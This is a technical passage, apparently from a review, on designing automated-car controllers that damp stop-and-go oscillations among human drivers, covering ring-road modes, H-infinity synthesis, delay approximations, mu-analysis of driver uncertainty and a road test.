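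The natural patterns of motion on a ring, called modes, are those that reproduce themselves after one lap, which means the product of all the cars' transfer functions must equal 1. A ring of n cars has 2n modes, each of which grows, shrinks or stays the same size over time. Traffic is stable if no mode grows.

The counting rule, which limits the H-infinity norm of the whole line to 1, is sufficient for this. If no steady oscillation gets larger in one lap, no growing oscillation can reproduce itself either. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle* (Cui, Seibold and colleagues, 2017) proves this with a theorem from complex analysis, which implies that for plant-stable cars the gain is largest for oscillations that neither grow nor shrink.

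The rule is not necessary, however, because a mode must return in step as well as at the right size, which means its trip round the ring must take a whole number of periods. In slow oscillations, each car lags the one ahead by about its time gap, so the slowest oscillation that fits on the ring has a period close to the sum of all the time gaps. The drivers may amplify even slower oscillations, but these cannot persist on the ring.

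To reduce the number of automated cars, Bahavarnia and Taha search for settings that keep every mode from growing, instead of requiring a gain of at most 1 at every frequency.

| Human drivers on the ring | Automated cars by the counting rule | Automated cars by the mode test |
|---|---|---|
| 24, identical | 5 | 4 |
| 24, settings vary by up to 15% | 6 | 5 |
| 12, settings vary by up to 5% | 3 | 1 |

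The first row follows from the table of gains. With 24 drivers and four automated cars, the time gaps add up to 21 seconds, and a more exact calculation gives a period of about 22 seconds for the slowest oscillation. At that period, one automated car offsets 6.2 drivers, which is more than the six it has to offset here. The counting rule allows only 5.5 because it also covers slower oscillations, which do not fit on this ring. Larger rings allow slower oscillations, and the two tests agree in the limit of an infinitely large ring.

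Variety among the drivers raised the number of automated cars needed by one under both tests. This result comes from one random set of drivers, so another set might give a different one.

### The price of using one car instead of three

The third row looks like the largest saving, since the automated share falls from 20 per cent to 7.7 per cent. Part of this drop comes from rounding up, because the counting rule requires only 2.2 automated cars for these 12 drivers.

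With one automated car instead of three, position errors on the ring are 27.66 per cent larger and the stability margin is 92.47 per cent smaller, falling from 0.0186 to 0.0014. This margin, called the real stability radius, is the size of the smallest change to the numbers in the model that could make the ring unstable. It takes into account changes that no driver could cause, such as a car suddenly responding to one on the far side of the ring, so the margin against realistic changes may be larger.

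A calculation with average drivers suggests why the margin is so small. The slowest oscillation that fits on this ring has a period of about 10.5 seconds. At that period the automated car can offset about 12.9 drivers, and it has to offset 12. If the drivers amplify slightly more than expected, or if a longer gap lets a slower oscillation fit on the ring, the traffic can become unstable.

### Does the ring result hold on an open road?

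On an open road, the leader can oscillate at any period, including those that would not fit on a ring. By the counting rule, the automated car that stabilises 12 drivers on the ring can offset only 2.2 on an open road. If that car and 12 average drivers followed a leader whose speed oscillated with a period of 16 seconds, the last car's speed oscillation would be about 21 per cent larger than the leader's.

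The result for 24 drivers and four automated cars applies much better to an open road. That group fails the head-to-tail test there, but it never enlarges an oscillation by more than about 1 per cent. The counting rule is therefore only slightly too strict for the larger ring. For the smaller ring, a design that would do poorly on a highway passes the mode test.

A second difference is that the automated car can remove a little of a disturbance on each lap of a ring, but has only one chance to do so on an open road.

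The automated car also has more control over the average speed on a ring than on a straight road. Molnár, Hopka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Virtual Rings on Highways* that if it slows down on a ring, every other car eventually has to slow down too, including the one ahead. On a straight road, the car ahead drives away, and the automated car is no longer following anyone.

### Can one automated car stabilise any number of drivers?

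On a ring, one automated car can in theory compensate for any number of human drivers. Cui and colleagues consider an automated car that drives like a person but also speeds up or slows down in proportion to how far its speed is from the ring's steady speed. If this extra response is strong enough, no mode grows.

The required strength of the automated car's response grows exponentially with the number of human-driven cars. For Bahavarnia and Taha's drivers, the counting rule requires a response of about 6 per second to offset 50 drivers, 24 per second for 100 and 270 per second for 200. At 24 per second, a speed error of 1 m/s would require an acceleration of 24 m/s², more than twice that of gravity.

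Cui and colleagues consider it a more fundamental obstacle that a disturbance grows among the human drivers before it reaches the automated car. If the car's speed errors stayed tiny, it would need little acceleration. In a simulated ring of 44 cars, they disturbed the driver just behind the automated car and tested four strengths of the automated car's response. With the three strongest, the automated car removed more of the disturbance than the drivers had added, so the disturbance eventually died away. But in all four runs, it had already grown to the same size when it first reached the automated car.

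A controller that acts only on its own car's motion, and only after a disturbance arrives, cannot prevent the disturbance's growth before it reaches the car. Bahavarnia and Taha's drivers each amplify only slightly, but a 14-second oscillation would still grow by a factor of about 2.7 while passing through 42 of them. Real drivers also create new disturbances all the time, so traffic with no growing modes can still be far from smooth.

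Zheng and colleagues also prove that one automated car can stabilise a ring. They correct one detail in Cui and colleagues' analysis, which treated the traffic as fully controllable apart from a shift of all the cars together. Zheng and colleagues show that the car can never control one quantity, the total of the gaps, because the ring's length is fixed. This does not prevent stability, because the total does not grow by itself.

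They assume the automated car has data on the speed and spacing of every vehicle on the ring, so their controller can react earlier than one that responds only to the car ahead. In their simulations, it smoothed the traffic faster than existing strategies. They also calculated that a ring with 5 per cent automated cars could run more than 6 per cent faster than before. Both results require data that an automated car on today's roads would not have.

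Molnár and colleagues prove that, on an open road, one automated car cannot stabilise an unlimited number of drivers by following the car ahead. If each driver has a gain above 1 at some frequency, their combined gain grows without limit as their number increases. To cancel it, the automated car would need a gain of zero at that frequency, which would mean not responding to the car ahead at all.

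They add that stability is often hard to achieve when around 10 per cent or less of the cars are automated and those cars respond only to traffic ahead. In one of their simulations, every fourth car was automated and the human drivers had a delay of 0.8 seconds. The last car slowed down about as much as the leader.

### Using data from the drivers behind

An automated car can compensate for more human drivers if it also receives data from vehicles behind it. Molnár and colleagues simulated a platoon of 12 vehicles in which one automated car received the speed of a human-driven car ten places further back. When the leader braked, every other vehicle slowed down less than the leader did. In this platoon, 8 per cent of the vehicles were automated and 17 per cent had radios. The automated car's gap varied more than it would have with ordinary ACC, but the car stayed far from a collision.

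That simulation tested only one braking manoeuvre, and meeting the head-to-tail condition at every frequency is harder. Molnár and colleagues fixed the car's response to its gap at a comfortable level, varied the other settings, and found no settings that met the condition with four human drivers behind the car. When the car had no vehicle ahead to follow, some settings met the condition even with ten drivers behind.

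*Connected Cruise and Traffic Control for Pairs of Connected Automated Vehicles* (Guo, Orosz and Molnar, 2023) considers two automated cars with human drivers between them. The automated cars exchange data by radio, and each responds to the other's motion as well as to nearby traffic, so the pair can stabilise the drivers in the middle. How often such pairs form depends on the share of cars that are automated and on whether the two cars are within radio range, which Molnár and colleagues put at a few hundred metres.

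## How is H-infinity control used to design the automated cars in a mixed platoon?

The number of human drivers that one automated car can offset depends heavily on the car's settings, and H-infinity synthesis is a systematic way to choose those settings. Engineers also use it for all-automated platoons, where they design every follower, but in a mixed platoon they design only the automated cars and have to treat the human drivers as fixed.

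### Setting up the problem

The engineer first chooses the disturbance. This is usually the acceleration of the car ahead, which an automated car can measure or receive by radio but cannot control. It can also be unexpected braking by a driver elsewhere in the line. The engineer then chooses the quantities that should stay small, such as the automated car's gap error, its acceleration command and the variation in speed of the last human-driven car behind it. After the engineer weights each quantity by frequency, an algorithm searches for the controller with the smallest worst-case gain from the disturbance to the weighted quantities.

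The drivers themselves act as a weight. Suppose m similar drivers follow an automated car, and everyone responds only to the car ahead. The engineer then wants to minimise the largest value of

|T_A(iω)| × |T_H(iω)|ᵐ

where T_A belongs to the automated car and T_H to a driver. Three drivers like the one that Hajdu and colleagues measured multiply a 15-second oscillation by 1.24 and a 5-second oscillation by 0.21. For the group to pass the head-to-tail test, the automated car needs a gain of at most 0.80 at 15 seconds. At 5 seconds the group would pass even if the automated car amplified the oscillation more than fourfold. A sensible designer would forbid that separately, for the sake of the first driver behind.

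The algorithm can change T_A but not T_H. The automated car can therefore help the drivers behind it only by passing on less of a disturbance, and it cannot help the drivers ahead.

### Designing for every subset of the platoon

Zhou and colleagues apply this idea to every consecutive subset of the platoon at once. For each subset, they divide the disturbance at the last vehicle by the disturbance at the first and call the result the damping ratio. A smaller ratio is better. The controller minimises the largest ratio in each subset. An automated car belongs to many subsets, some with drivers ahead of it and some with drivers behind, and the same settings must work for all of them.

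Bahavarnia, Ji and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Constrained CAV Platoon Control Problem* that the largest gain over all frequencies equals exactly 1 for every string-stable car. Minimising it for the automated car alone therefore cannot distinguish a car that damps strongly from one that barely damps. Zhou and colleagues instead minimise the largest gain within the range of frequencies that contains most of the acceleration of human-driven cars in stop-and-go traffic. The standard tool for finding such a range is the fast Fourier transform, which splits a recorded signal into its component oscillations and measures the strength of each.

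Bahavarnia and colleagues restate the control law and compare the method with their own. The automated car's command is

k1 × gap error + k2 × speed difference + k3 × own acceleration + k4 × radioed acceleration of the car ahead

The car keeps a time gap of 1 second, takes about 0.45 seconds to carry out a command and receives radio data 0.1 seconds late. The paper's main comparison covers frequencies from 0.5 to 2.5 radians per second, or periods of 2.5 to 12.6 seconds. The earlier method gives k1 = 0.92, k2 = 1.32, k3 = −0.92 and k4 = 0.72, with a largest gain of 0.867 in this band. The paper's method gives k1 = 0.42, k2 = 0.48, k3 = −1.01 and k4 = 1.32, and lowers the largest gain to 0.676.

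Finding such settings is a non-convex problem. The worst gain has several local minima over the four settings, so a search that only moves to lower gains can stop at one that isn't the lowest. Bahavarnia and colleagues therefore search in two stages. A standard H-infinity solver first finds settings that make the car string stable at all frequencies. A second search starts from those settings and reduces the largest gain in the band, rejecting any settings that break string stability. They also limit k1 to k4, because an unrestricted search can return values too large for a real car. They call the result "near-optimal" and acknowledge that it can depend on where the first stage ends.

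Zhou and colleagues tested their design in simulations that included recorded trajectories of human-driven cars, and report that it dampened stop-and-go disturbances effectively. Recorded trajectories are a more realistic test than a smooth artificial oscillation because they contain the irregular braking of real people. But a recording made without the automated car cannot show how the drivers behind it would have responded, so a simulation still needs a model of those drivers.

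### What a guarantee for one band leaves out

The next table gives the gains of both designs, together with the gain of the driver measured by Hajdu and colleagues.

| Period | In the design band? | Measured driver | Zhou and colleagues' settings | Bahavarnia and colleagues' settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Yes | 0.593 | 0.635 | 0.673 |
| 10 s | Yes | 1.032 | 0.811 | 0.592 |
| 15 s | No | 1.075 | 0.901 | 0.808 |
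| 30 s | No | 1.042 | 0.973 | 0.991 |
| 60 s | No | 1.014 | 0.993 | 0.9995 |

The newer design is far better at 10 seconds and still better at 15, but worse at 30 and 60. At 30 seconds, it removes less than 1 per cent of the oscillation, while a single driver adds more than 4 per cent. Neither design can offset even one such driver at 30 seconds.

The optimisation caused this loss at low frequencies. With a time gap of 1 second, the car damps very slow oscillations only if k1/2 + k2 + k3 + k4 − 1 is positive. The older settings give a margin of 0.58, while the newer ones give zero to four decimal places, so the optimisation removed the margin outside the band to improve the result inside it. By the counting rule, a car with no margin cannot offset any drivers for the slowest oscillations.

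This band also hardly overlaps the range of periods that the measured driver amplifies. That driver amplifies oscillations with periods longer than about nine seconds, and the band stops at 12.6 seconds. The period that driver amplifies most, 15 seconds, lies outside the band, as does the period amplified most by the driver in Monteil and colleagues' example, about 36 seconds.

The mismatch may arise partly because the band was derived from acceleration data. A speed swing of 10 km/h requires six times as much acceleration when it repeats every 10 seconds as when it repeats every 60 seconds. Slow waves therefore contribute little to the data, even when they change every car's speed a lot.

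The band can instead come from a driver model. *Using Empirical Trajectory Data to Design Connected Autonomous Vehicle Controllers* (2020) calculates the frequency below which each driver amplifies oscillations, and uses these values to find the most critical frequency for the whole group. The automated car's settings must then keep the product of all the gains at or below 1. Li and colleagues use the same kind of condition. Their band starts at zero frequency, so it includes the slow oscillations that the acceleration band misses, but its accuracy depends on the driver model.

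Widening the acceleration band also helps, but it raises the largest gain within the band. Bahavarnia and colleagues redesigned the car for several lower limits of the band. The largest gain was 0.567 when the band included periods up to 9 seconds, 0.821 for periods up to 21 seconds, and 0.963 for periods up to 63 seconds. At a period of 63 seconds, even a gain of 0.963 is enough to offset three of the measured drivers, whereas the design for the narrower band offsets practically none.

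### Drivers as a model or as a disturbance

Like the calculations above, *Output Feedback Controller Design for a Mixed Traffic Flow System* (Mousavi, Bahrami and Kouvelas, 2021) includes human drivers in the system model. It considers a ring road where one automated car has a robust controller. The human drivers differ from one another, but all follow the optimal velocity model, which in its standard form has no reaction delay. *Human Driving Centered Gain Scheduling Control of Mixed Platoons* (2023) compares a fixed H-infinity controller with a gain-scheduled one, whose settings change with conditions. Both reduced the effect of random variation in human driving, and the scheduled controller did better mainly at high speeds. Some dependence on speed is to be expected, because the linear model of a driver changes with speed.

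H-infinity control can treat a driver's motion as an unknown signal with finite energy instead of modelling the driver. A bound on the H-infinity norm then limits how much of that energy can reach the other cars. This limit holds however the person drives, and calculating it doesn't require the driver's reaction time. Because the method assumes the driver's motion is independent of what the automated car does, designers can use it to calculate how much a driver disturbs the automated cars, but not whether an automated car smooths the motion of the human-driven cars behind it.

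*Robustness analysis of platoon control for mixed types of vehicles* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) uses both representations. It treats human-driven cars without a radio as outside disturbances and includes those with a radio in the model. These connected drivers follow the same control law as the automated cars, with the same gains. The paper mentions that people react slowly, but its equations contain no reaction delay and it assumes perfect communication, so a connected driver in this model is in effect another automated car.

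In the simulation of 20 followers, two of which have no radio, the gaps and speeds settle as intended. The drivers without a radio cause little trouble because the settings make the other cars respond to them about 35,000 times more weakly than to each other. This makes the norm small, but a car directly behind a braking driver has to respond to that driver to avoid a collision.

Wang and colleagues also calculated the norm for 100 vehicles with different shares of drivers without a radio. It stayed low until the share reached 50 per cent, where it peaked. The norm measures how strongly these drivers disturb the connected cars, but not how much the drivers amplify disturbances that reach them, so the low value at 40 per cent does not show that traffic would stay smooth.

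*Connected and Automated Vehicle Trajectory Control in Stochastic Heterogeneous Traffic Flow* (2025) represents each driver with a linearised optimal velocity model, plus a disturbance signal for unexpected accelerations and errors in predicting them. To handle cars in any order, the method treats each group of neighbouring cars of the same type as one "long vehicle". It then designs a controller for a group of human-driven cars followed by a group of automated ones.

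In one simulation with ten cars and a delay of 1 second, the first driver brakes at 2 m/s² for four seconds from a steady speed of 12 m/s. The second driver slows by 2.1 m/s, but the automated car two places further back slows by only 0.4 m/s.

Three features of the method make it less informative about real drivers:

- Treating a group as one vehicle ignores the amplification inside it.
- The drivers' settings do not come from measurements. The algorithm solves for values that satisfy a string-stability condition, and gives drivers and automated cars the same values.
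- The delay is a communication delay. It also appears in the drivers' equation, where it has the same effect as a reaction delay, but it has the same value as the automated cars' delay.

The paper is also unclear about which vehicles the controller controls. According to the text, the control gains also apply to the human-driven group, but in the matrices the control input has no effect on that group.

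Ren (2026), in *Disturbance String Stability and H∞-Based Robust Control for Heterogeneous Vehicle Platoons*, deals with disturbances of limited energy in platoons of dissimilar vehicles. The vehicles may respond only to the one ahead or also to the one behind. Each controller directly regulates the spacing between neighbours rather than each vehicle's position. Ren converts the stability conditions into linear matrix inequalities, which computers can solve efficiently. The design covers a broader range of disturbances than a change in the leader's speed, but it requires a controller for the spacing between every pair of neighbours. Ren does not include human drivers or their reaction delays in the problem, so a person could enter it only as a disturbance.

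The choice between the two representations therefore depends on where the driver is. The automated cars barely influence a driver ahead of them, so the design can reasonably treat that driver as an unknown signal, which avoids the errors of a fitted model. The design is meant to change what a driver behind the cars does, so it needs a model of that driver's response.

### Using data from the drivers behind

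Such a model matters even more if the automated car also responds to the drivers behind it, as in leading cruise control, where the car follows the traffic ahead while leading the traffic behind.

Suppose the automated car receives the gap and speed of the driver directly behind it. Let μ be its response to an error in that driver's gap, and k its response to an error in that driver's speed, both measured from steady driving. In the linear model its transfer function becomes

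T_A(s) = (a3 s + a1) / (s² + a2 s + a1 − μ(1 − T_H) − k s T_H)

The driver's transfer function T_H has not changed, but it now appears in the denominator of the automated car's transfer function. When μ and k are negative, the automated car slows slightly if the driver behind has fallen back or is driving too fast.

For example, the driver model of Zheng and colleagues has no delay, and its settings at 54 km/h are a1 = 0.942, a2 = 1.5 and a3 = 0.9. An automated car with the same settings and no data from behind has a gain of 1.024 for a 14-second oscillation, the same as a driver's. With μ = k = −1, which *Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* also uses, the gain falls to 0.60.

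In this example, most of this improvement comes from a longer gap. The car keeps a larger distance from the car ahead whenever the whole line speeds up, because it brakes when the driver behind exceeds the original steady speed. Its effective time gap grows from 0.64 to about 2.4 seconds. A car that used only data from ahead, with a2 raised to give the same 2.4-second gap, would have a gain of 0.64.

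The full study of *Leading Cruise Control in Mixed Traffic Flow* found that using data from vehicles behind the automated car gives a designer a wider choice of settings. This makes room to satisfy other requirements as well, for instance a limit on comfort or spacing, but the additional settings do not necessarily make the car damp disturbances more.

Using data from behind also creates a loop, because the automated car affects the driver behind, whose response then affects the automated car. A car that uses only data from ahead remains plant stable however badly the engineer has modelled the drivers behind, although it may damp disturbances too little for them. In leading cruise control, a wrong driver model can make the automated car itself unstable. The study found that some settings for data from behind fail the plant-stability test even when the driver model is exact. The connected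 pairs of automated cars that Guo and colleagues describe also form such a loop, which passes through all the drivers between the two cars.

### How do design methods handle delays?

Delays complicate H-infinity synthesis because standard algorithms describe a system's state by a finite list of numbers, such as gaps, speeds and accelerations. With a delay, the state also includes a continuous stretch of past motion, which a finite list cannot represent exactly. Designers therefore usually replace the delay factor e^(−sτ) with an approximation.

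Zhou and colleagues use Taylor series, which replace the sine and cosine in the gain test with short polynomials:

cos ωτ ≈ 1 − (ωτ)²/2 and sin ωτ ≈ ωτ − (ωτ)³/6

The string-stability test is then pω⁴ + qω² + r ≥ 0, where p, q and r depend on the settings and the delay. Zhou and colleagues require all three to be non-negative. Bahavarnia and colleagues note that this excludes some good designs, because the test is also met when q is negative, as long as p and r are positive and q² is less than 4pr.

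The Taylor series is accurate only if the delay is short compared with the period of the oscillation. For a radio delay of 0.1 seconds, the error in the cosine is less than 0.0002 throughout the design band. For a delay of 1.5 seconds, the approximate cosine at the top of the band is about −6, although a cosine cannot be below −1.

Bahavarnia and colleagues instead use a Padé approximation, which replaces the delay factor with a ratio of two polynomials. This ratio has a magnitude of exactly 1 at every frequency, as a true delay does, so its only error is in timing. They use fifth-order polynomials, which keep the timing error negligible throughout the band even with a delay of 1.5 seconds.

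They attribute the better performance of their design partly to this approximation. That seems unlikely, because the Taylor series is already very accurate for a 0.1-second delay. Their new settings also satisfy Zhou and colleagues' stricter conditions, so the older method could in principle have found them, and the improvement probably comes from a better search.

With a 1.5-second delay, the Taylor method is unusable, but the new method still finds a string-stable car with a largest gain of 0.867 in the band. The setting for the radioed acceleration, k4, falls from 1.32 to 0.02, so the car relies almost entirely on its own sensors. The result shows that the method can set aside late data that is useless, but not that it can make such data useful. Bahavarnia and colleagues cite maximum delays of 10 to 500 milliseconds for platooning, so 1.5 seconds is well beyond what a designer would normally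 have to accept.

Human reaction delays are long enough for the choice of approximation to matter. For example, one driver damps every oscillation at delays of up to about 0.75 seconds. If we keep only the ω² term of the Taylor expansion, this driver fails the test above 0.69 seconds, so the error in this case is on the safe side.

A low-order Padé approximation can instead underestimate how much a driver amplifies oscillations. With a delay of 0.9 seconds, the same driver has a gain of 1.16 for seven-second oscillations. A first-order approximation effectively shortens the delay at that frequency to 0.86 seconds, which lowers the gain to 1.10. Over ten such drivers, the designer would expect an oscillation to grow by a factor of 2.7 when it would really grow by a factor of about 4.5. A second-order approximation removes nearly all of this error. Each order adds one number per driver to the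 list that describes the system, so a fifth-order approximation for ten drivers would add fifty.

The 2025 controller for randomly ordered traffic avoids approximating the delay in its main design condition, a matrix inequality that covers every delay from zero up to a chosen maximum. But that condition limits only the overall effect of the drivers' unexpected accelerations. For string stability, *Connected and Automated Vehicle Trajectory Control in Stochastic Heterogeneous Traffic Flow* uses a Taylor series that assumes a small delay, and then simulates delays of 1 and 2 seconds.

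With the published settings, the part of the string-stability condition that contains the delay holds for a 1-second delay but fails for a 2-second delay. The exact gain test also fails at 2 seconds. These settings give a time gap of 2.4 seconds, but a driver with a 2-second delay would need a gap of more than 4 seconds to damp every oscillation.

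## Does the guarantee hold when drivers' habits and delays are not known exactly?

The calculations so far treat each driver's settings and reaction delay as known. In real traffic, these values are uncertain, and a design that suits the average driver may fail behind someone who keeps a shorter gap or responds more weakly. Hajdu and colleagues calculated how far the actual values can differ from the assumed ones before string stability is no longer guaranteed. They studied connected cruise control, in which one automated car uses data radioed from several human-driven cars ahead.

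### A car that listens to three drivers

In their main case, three human-driven cars travel ahead of the automated car and broadcast their speeds. The automated car uses the rule

acceleration = a (desired speed for the gap − own speed) + b1 (speed of the car directly ahead − own speed) + b2 (speed of the middle car − own speed) + b3 (speed of the lead car − own speed)

and every term takes effect 0.6 seconds late. In the design called A below, a = 0.4, b1 = 0.2 and b2 = b3 = 0.3 per second.

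The aim is head-to-tail string stability between the lead car and the automated car. The lead car's motion reaches the automated car by three routes: directly by radio, through the middle car, and through both drivers in turn. If the two drivers are alike, the overall transfer function is

G = T3 + T_H T2 + T_H² T1

where T_H belongs to a driver, and T1, T2 and T3 are the automated car's responses to the nearest, middle and lead cars.

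For an oscillation with a period of about 13 seconds (0.5 radians per second), each measured driver has a gain of 1.07. If the automated car's speed response depended only on the car directly ahead (b1 = 0.8), its oscillation would be 1.01 times as large as the lead car's. Design A spreads the same total response over three cars, which reduces this ratio to 0.23. Each driver repeats the motion of the car ahead about two seconds late, so the three signals are out of step and partly cancel.

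### Separating the known from the unknown

Hajdu and colleagues describe a driver by four numbers, κ, α, β and τ. The desired speed rises with the gap at a rate κ, equal to 1 divided by the time gap. The driver corrects the difference between desired and actual speed with strength α, and any difference in speed from the car ahead with strength β. The reaction delay is τ. In the earlier notation, a1 = ακ, a2 = α + β and a3 = β. The measured driver has κ = 0.6, α = 0.2 and β = 0.4, all per second, and τ = 0.9 seconds.

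The first step is to write each uncertain number as its nominal value plus an error. If α is nominally 0.2 but may be wrong by 20 per cent, then α = 0.2 + 0.04δ, where δ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The driver's correction then splits into a known part, 0.2 times the speed error, and an unknown part, 0.04δ times the speed error. In a block diagram, the unknown part is a separate box that takes in a signal, multiplies it by δ and feeds the result back.

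Repeating this for all four numbers and both drivers gives eight boxes, which together form a diagonal matrix Δ. A second matrix, M, contains everything else, including the nominal drivers, the automated car and the size of each possible error. The lead driver needs no box, because that car's motion is the input and can be anything.

A delay is harder to separate because it does not multiply a signal by a real number. An error of τ̃ seconds in the delay multiplies an oscillation by e^(−iωτ̃), which shifts it in time. The Rekasius substitution replaces this factor with a fraction:

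e^(−iωτ̃) = (1 − iωϑ) / (1 + iωϑ), where ϑ = tan(ωτ̃/2) / ω

The two sides are exactly equal. The numerator and denominator have the same magnitude and each contribute half of the shift, so the fraction changes only the timing. At any one frequency, each possible delay error corresponds to one real value of ϑ, so ϑ can be given lower and upper bounds like the other unknowns.

A first-order Padé approximation has the same form but sets ϑ to τ̃/2 at every frequency, which is accurate only for slow oscillations. The Rekasius substitution avoids this inaccuracy by letting ϑ vary with frequency, and it works for frequencies below π/τ̃. For a delay error τ̃ of 0.18 seconds, which is 20 per cent of the driver's delay, that range includes every oscillation with a period longer than 0.36 seconds.

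The last step turns string stability itself into a box. The gain |G| is at most 1 exactly when 1 − Gδc is never zero for any complex number δc smaller than 1 in magnitude. (If the gain were larger than 1, δc = 1/G would be small enough to make it zero.) Adding δc to Δ combines the uncertainty and the stability requirement into one condition:

det(I − MΔ) ≠ 0

When this determinant is zero, some set of signals can circulate through the boxes and reproduce itself exactly.

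### What does μ below 1 guarantee?

The structured singular value μ measures how close the system is to that point. At each frequency,

μ = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ that makes the determinant zero)

where the size of Δ is the magnitude of its largest entry. (This μ is unrelated to the controller setting of the same name in leading cruise control.) If μ is below 1, even the smallest Δ that breaks the condition lies outside the stated range. If μ is below 1 at every frequency, the automated car is head-to-tail string stable behind every pair of drivers in the range, including pairs who err in opposite directions. With no uncertainty, μ is simply the gain |G|.

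The exact value of μ is hard to compute because the search for the smallest Δ can stop at a local minimum, so standard software calculates an upper and a lower bound instead. The guarantee holds if the upper bound is below 1 and fails for some driver in the range if the lower bound is above 1. In the cases that Hajdu and colleagues studied, the two bounds are nearly equal.

For this guarantee, Hajdu and colleagues assume that every driver in the range is plant stable and that the automated car's delay is exactly 0.6 seconds. The drivers' parameters may be unknown, but they must stay constant. The researchers leave parameters that change during a drive to future work.

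### Why an ordinary H-infinity bound is too cautious

A plain H-infinity test also bounds the effect of an unknown block, but it uses only the block's overall size, so it has to allow for errors that no driver could make.

For example, suppose that an error in the middle driver's response affects the driver behind with a strength of 10, and that the driver behind has no effect on the middle driver. The two errors then cannot form a loop, so no errors, however large, can make the determinant zero, and μ is 0. The H-infinity test would allow errors of only 0.1, because it treats the rear driver's error as if it could also act on the driver ahead. A real platoon has this one-way structure, since each human driver responds only to the car in front.

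The plain test also allows errors to be complex numbers, although the actual errors in drivers' parameters are real numbers. If the delay is wrong by up to 0.18 seconds, an oscillation at 1 radian per second shifts in time by up to that much but keeps its size. A disc of complex numbers large enough to contain these shifts also includes responses that are 18 per cent too strong. A design that must also tolerate those responses can tolerate less of the error that does occur.

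### How much uncertainty can a design tolerate?

Hajdu and colleagues first consider a single follower with κ = 0.6 per second and a delay of 0.7 seconds, and allow equal percentage errors in both. Once the uncertainty exceeds about 8 per cent, no choice of α and β keeps the follower string stable in every case. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.65, it remains string stable in every case at 4 per cent uncertainty but not at 6 per cent.

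This limit comes mostly from the rule that the time gap must exceed twice the delay. If κ and the delay are both 9.1 per cent higher than assumed, the time gap is exactly twice the delay, and no settings work. The limit from μ analysis is slightly lower because one pair of settings must work for the whole range.

The guarantee holds under more uncertainty when the delay is shorter. In *Robust stability of connected cruise controllers*, Hajdu, Ge and colleagues (2019) replace part of the delay with a gradual lag in the engine and brakes, so that delay and lag total 0.6 seconds. By the same reasoning, the limit rises to about 18 per cent, and their chart covers uncertainties of up to 15 per cent.

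The four-car design tolerates more uncertainty because it does not need each driver to be string stable. But uncertainty above 30 per cent in the drivers' parameters still removes the safe region for most of the settings that Hajdu and colleagues examined. The table compares three designs that share a = 0.4 and b1 = 0.2. Its last column gives an upper limit on the uncertainty each design can tolerate, because it uses only the approximation for very slow oscillations.

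| Design | b2 | b3 | Tolerated uncertainty, from μ analysis | Upper limit from slow oscillations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | At least 20% | 21% |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | At least 10%, but less than 20% | 14% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | Less than 10% | 2% |

All three designs are string stable behind the nominal drivers, so a designer who checked only those drivers could choose C.

Drivers who keep short gaps and respond weakly amplify slow oscillations the most, so the worst case has κ at the top of its range and α and β at the bottom. The reaction delay does not affect this limit. If κ is 20 per cent higher than assumed and α and β are 20 per cent lower, a driver's gain for a 30-second oscillation rises from 1.04 to 1.14. Design A is close to its limit at that point, so better knowledge of the drivers' delays alone would hardly extend its guarantee.

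A simpler check is to calculate the safe settings for several different drivers and keep the settings that work for all of them. This covers only the drivers tried, not everyone in the range as μ does. *Leveraging Cooperative Connected Automated Vehicles for Mixed Traffic Safety* (2024) uses this check for two connected automated cars and finds a large region of settings that remain string stable. It varies four driver parameters (the two sensitivities, the gap at which the driver stops, and the gap at which the driver reaches free-driving speed) but not reaction delay.

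### The road test

Hajdu and colleagues tested designs A and B on a single-lane public road where dense traffic caused repeated braking. Three people drove ahead of the automated car, and all the cars broadcast their position and speed ten times a second. The table gives the standard deviation of each car's acceleration in m/s².

| Car | Run with design A | Run with design B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead driver | 1.286 | 1.109 |
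| Middle driver | 1.235 | 1.093 |
| Driver directly ahead | 1.592 | 1.421 |
| Automated car | 0.929 | 0.906 |
| Automated car relative to lead driver | 0.722 | 0.817 |

With both designs, the automated car drove more smoothly than any of the human-driven ones. In the run with design A, the driver directly ahead braked at up to 8 m/s², while the automated car never exceeded 4 m/s². With design B, the automated car exceeded 4 m/s², even though the driver ahead braked very hard less often than in the run with design A.

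Hajdu and colleagues conclude that the more robust design performs better. The runs took place in different traffic, so they illustrate this claim more than they test it. In the run with design B, the lead car drove more smoothly, and so did the automated car in absolute terms. The two human drivers behind the lead car also amplified its variations by 28 per cent in that run, compared with 24 per cent in the other.

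Design A would probably have done better even if both drivers had matched the model exactly, because it uses the lead car's speed and design B does not. For the 13-second oscillation with nominal drivers, the calculated gain is 0.23 for design A and 0.52 for design B. A direct test of robustness would repeat the same lead-car motion with drivers whose parameters lie inside and outside the stated range.

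### Estimating drivers on the road

An automated car could instead estimate how the people around it drive. Ge and Orosz (2018), in *Connected cruise control among human-driven vehicles*, do this with the latest 15 seconds of speeds and positions received by radio. For each delay from 0.2 to 2 seconds, in steps of 0.1, their program finds the values of α, β and κ that best fit the data, then keeps the delay with the smallest error. Each fit is a short calculation, so the car can update its estimates as it drives.

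Ge and Orosz design the controller for the drivers' average behaviour, so any stability result applies to that average, not to every driver in a range. The estimates also describe the past 15 seconds, about one cycle of the oscillation that the measured driver amplifies most. In steady traffic, the data contain little information, because many combinations of settings fit a driver who hardly changes speed. One solution would be to choose the nominal driver from the estimates and use μ analysis to cover the remaining error.

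*Infrastructure assisted adaptive driving to stabilise heterogeneous vehicle strings* (Wang, 2018) moves the estimation to the roadside, where sensors track every vehicle and a computer estimates their settings and predicts when a disturbance will arrive. If the line would amplify the disturbance, the computer sends new settings to the one connected car, which returns to its normal settings afterwards.

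In Wang's example, five cars with ACC follow a leader at time gaps of 1.2 seconds, which is too short for string stability. If the connected car is last, raising its time gap to 3 seconds makes the line head-to-tail string stable. If it is third, it needs a time gap of 4.8 seconds, or 144 metres at 108 km/h. The car changes its time gap gradually over 15 seconds to avoid starting a second disturbance. Even so, going from 1.2 to 3 seconds at that speed adds 54 metres to the gap, so the car has to drive an average of 3.6 m/s slower than the car ahead during the change.

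The guarantee holds only if the estimated settings are correct. Wang also simulated 10 per cent errors in the other cars' control gains and random errors in how quickly they carry out commands, and the connected car still suppressed the disturbance. But these tests used only one manoeuvre by the lead car, so they do not prove that every error up to 10 per cent is safe. The other cars ran ACC, whose settings stay fixed, so the result does not show that the method would work with human drivers.

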